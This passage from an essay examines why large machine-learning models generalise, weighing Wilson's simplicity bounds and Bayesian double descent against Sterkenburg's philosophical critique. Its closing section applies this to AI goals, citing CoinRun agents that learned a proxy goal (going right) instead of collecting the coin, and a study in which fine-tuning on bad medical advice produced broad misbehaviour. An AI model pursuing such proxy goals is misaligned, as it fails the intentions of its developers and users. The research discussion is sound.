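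Wilson also revives the claim from Hubinger's 2019 posts that larger models are simpler. Wilson writes that, after training, models with more parameters can take less memory to store than models with fewer. Recent bounds for language models also become tighter as the models grow. This is better evidence than Hubinger had, because it measures simplicity separately from prediction. But Wilson calls the reason for the effect an open question. Part of the suggested answer relies on experiments with randomly guessed weights, and Peleg and Hein found no benefit from width when they used that method.

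### Bayesian double descent

Polson and Sokolov defend the older theory on Bayesian grounds. A Bayesian who compares models of different sizes assumes a prior probability for each size and, within each size, for each setting of the weights. The Bayesian version of Occam's razor, which favoured the arithmetic progression over the cubic formula, applies to the comparison between sizes. Polson and Sokolov attribute the second descent to the prior on the weights.

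In a simple case, the data give a separate estimate of each coefficient, with noise variance s². If the prior for the coefficient is centred on zero and has variance v, the best estimate is

v / (v + s²) × the estimate from the data.

If s² is 0.09, a coefficient with a prior variance of 0.81 keeps 90 per cent of its estimated value, while one with a prior variance of 0.01 keeps 10 per cent. A model can therefore have many extra coefficients without making erratic predictions, as long as their prior variances shrink quickly enough.

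The Bayesian Information Criterion, a common shortcut for comparing models, subtracts (k/2) ln n from the log probability of the data under the best-fitting version of a model with k parameters, where n is the number of examples. With 20 examples, the deduction is about 9 for a polynomial with six coefficients and 76 for one with 51. Polson and Sokolov explain that the approximation behind this formula is poor when parameters outnumber examples. The deduction does not account for the prior, and if the prior keeps most of the 51 coefficients close to zero, the model is much less flexible than the deduction implies. A Bayesian can therefore prefer smaller models in general and still expect a particular large one to predict well.

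The results on tuned penalties fit a Bayesian interpretation. In linear regression, the best penalty strength λ is the one a Bayesian would use if each weight's prior variance equaled the mean of the squared true weights. Nakkiran and colleagues note that an ideal Bayesian learner's error, averaged over the prior, never rises with more data or a larger model. On this view, a peak in error means the learner's penalty or prior doesn't suit the problem.

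The account has been worked out mainly for polynomials and similar models. As Chicago Booth's *Why AI Models Work When Theory Suggests They Shouldn’t* also points out, these are far from the huge networks in which double descent attracts most attention. Under this account, a large model predicts well if its prior suits the data, but we still need to know why a neural network's implicit prior would suit photographs or text.

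### The step without a theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues, who are philosophers of science, agree that no experiment has contradicted the classical theorems. The theorems give no guarantee for complex classes, but a complex class may still predict well on the distributions people meet in practice. The experiments refuted a rule of thumb, found in a leading textbook that Wilson quotes, that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly".

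Sterkenburg and colleagues nonetheless think the newer accounts leave a gap. They find the same three steps in the work of Belkin, Bartlett, Wilson and others: training has an implicit bias that selects one of the many exact fits, this bias favours simple models, and simple models predict well. Theorists have proved the first step for some linear models, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem for the third. Calling the preference for simple models "Occam's razor" makes it look as though the classical theory supports it, although that theory concerns classes of models rather than individual models.

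Wilson's bound uses K, the description length of an individual model, but its proof relies on the size of a class of models, so it does not supply the missing theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the bound as essentially structural risk minimization, with description lengths supplying the weights. At most 2^K models can have K-bit descriptions, so a short description puts a model in a small class. A squiggle and a straight line that fit the data equally well therefore get the same guarantee if both were assigned ten-bit codes before the data were seen.

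They add that bounds of this kind are tight only if a model that fits the data also has a short description in the language chosen beforehand. No theorem guarantees that such a model exists. Lotfi and colleagues expect one because real datasets contain a "tremendous amount of structure", but Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this is exactly the kind of assumption that needs justifying.

### Simplicity in which language?

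A model's description length depends on the language used to describe it. Wilson answers this objection with the invariance theorem. A compiler can translate programs from one general-purpose language into another, so changing the language lengthens any description by at most the length of the shortest compiler. Wilson puts that length at no more than a few kilobytes, which is negligible for datasets of many terabytes.

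This reply depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose a model takes 1,000 bits to describe in one language and 9,000 bits in another, because the second description must include a one-kilobyte compiler. With 50,000 examples, the added term in the bound is 8 percentage points in the first language and 25 in the second. With 50 million examples, it is below 1 point in either language.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that the theorem also depends on whether we choose the languages first. If we fix two languages and then consider ever longer sequences of data, the difference in description length per observation shrinks towards zero. But if we first fix a particular sequence or model, we can then find two languages whose description lengths for it differ by any amount we like.

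Sterkenburg also points out that any computable learner prefers simplicity in some language, because every probability distribution corresponds to a way of assigning description lengths in which likelier things have shorter descriptions. The claim that neural networks prefer simple functions is therefore informative only when someone specifies the language independently of what the networks learn. Mingard, Rees and co-workers did this by using a standard compression method. Sterkenburg considers their result interesting but doubts that it adds anything to suggest that the method approximates a universal measure of simplicity.

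### Three possible justifications

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify the preference for simple models, and endorse none of them.

The boldest explanation for good prediction is that the world is simple. The philosopher E. K. Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning that we can't ultimately justify, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Someone who accepts this could say that models predict well because whatever produced the data is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general metaphysical claim hard to believe. The success of machine learning might be evidence for the claim, but then we can't also use it to explain that success.

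Perhaps people make the data simple instead. Scientists and engineers decide what to record, how to classify it and which examples belong together, and these decisions may leave simple patterns for a learner to find. This is plausible for curated, labelled photographs but less so for text from the internet, which developers mostly collect as they find it.

The most modest approach is to look for assumptions that hold in one domain. Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that real photographs have particular statistical regularities, including correlations between many pixels at once, which deep networks are well suited to detect. This explanation can be tested, and it fits Teney and colleagues' finding that a weaker preference for simplicity works better on some other tasks. But it does not provide a general principle, and the regularities it identifies need not be a form of simplicity.

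The dispute is therefore mostly about explanation. Wilson and his critics accept the same theorems, and they agree that good prediction requires a match between the learner's bias and the data. For Wilson, a bound that holds for an actual trained network, together with evidence that both networks and real data are compressible, is enough to remove the mystery. Sterkenburg and colleagues want to know why the bias matches the data. They are right that the bound doesn't answer this, but it is more than a relabelling, because it depends on the measured size of a compressed network, which could have been too large to guarantee anything. Further experiments could show how far the match extends and what produces it.

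### Simple goals

None of this supports inferring that a goal is likely because it is simple. The invariance theorem is little help when the data don't distinguish between two goals. If changing the language adds 8,000 bits to the description of one goal and none to the other, the prior odds between them change by a factor of 2^8,000. Only examples on which the two goals make different predictions can overcome this, and the original CoinRun levels contain none. The difference in description length between two goals may be much smaller than 8,000 bits. Carlsmith estimated about 50 bits for a model that already has the relevant concepts.

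Which goal is simpler in CoinRun also depends on the language used to describe it. "Touch the coin" is short in a language that has a word for each object in the game, but the right-hand end of the level needs a longer description. In a language built from movements and pixels, "keep going right" is short, while a coin is a particular arrangement of colours that takes many bits to specify. The agents mostly learned to go right. If we conclude from this that going right was the simpler goal for them, we have inferred the language from the result and can't use it to explain the result.

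The inference that a simple goal is the intended one is even weaker. Wilson's bound is the same for a coin-seeking agent and a wall-seeking agent if their descriptions are equally long, and it covers only levels like those in training. The three justifications don't favor either agent. The laws of nature can be simple without developers' wishes being simple. CoinRun's designers did put a simple pattern into their data by placing every coin at the end of the level, but that pattern made the proxy work.

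A local assumption could support a claim about goals if someone tested it in the relevant kind of training. The study of models fine-tuned on bad medical advice comes closest to such a test. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions by parameter norm and stability, both defined independently of the models' behavior. They could therefore have found that training usually reached the larger-norm solution, but they didn't. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for an intended goal and a proxy that fit the training data equally well.
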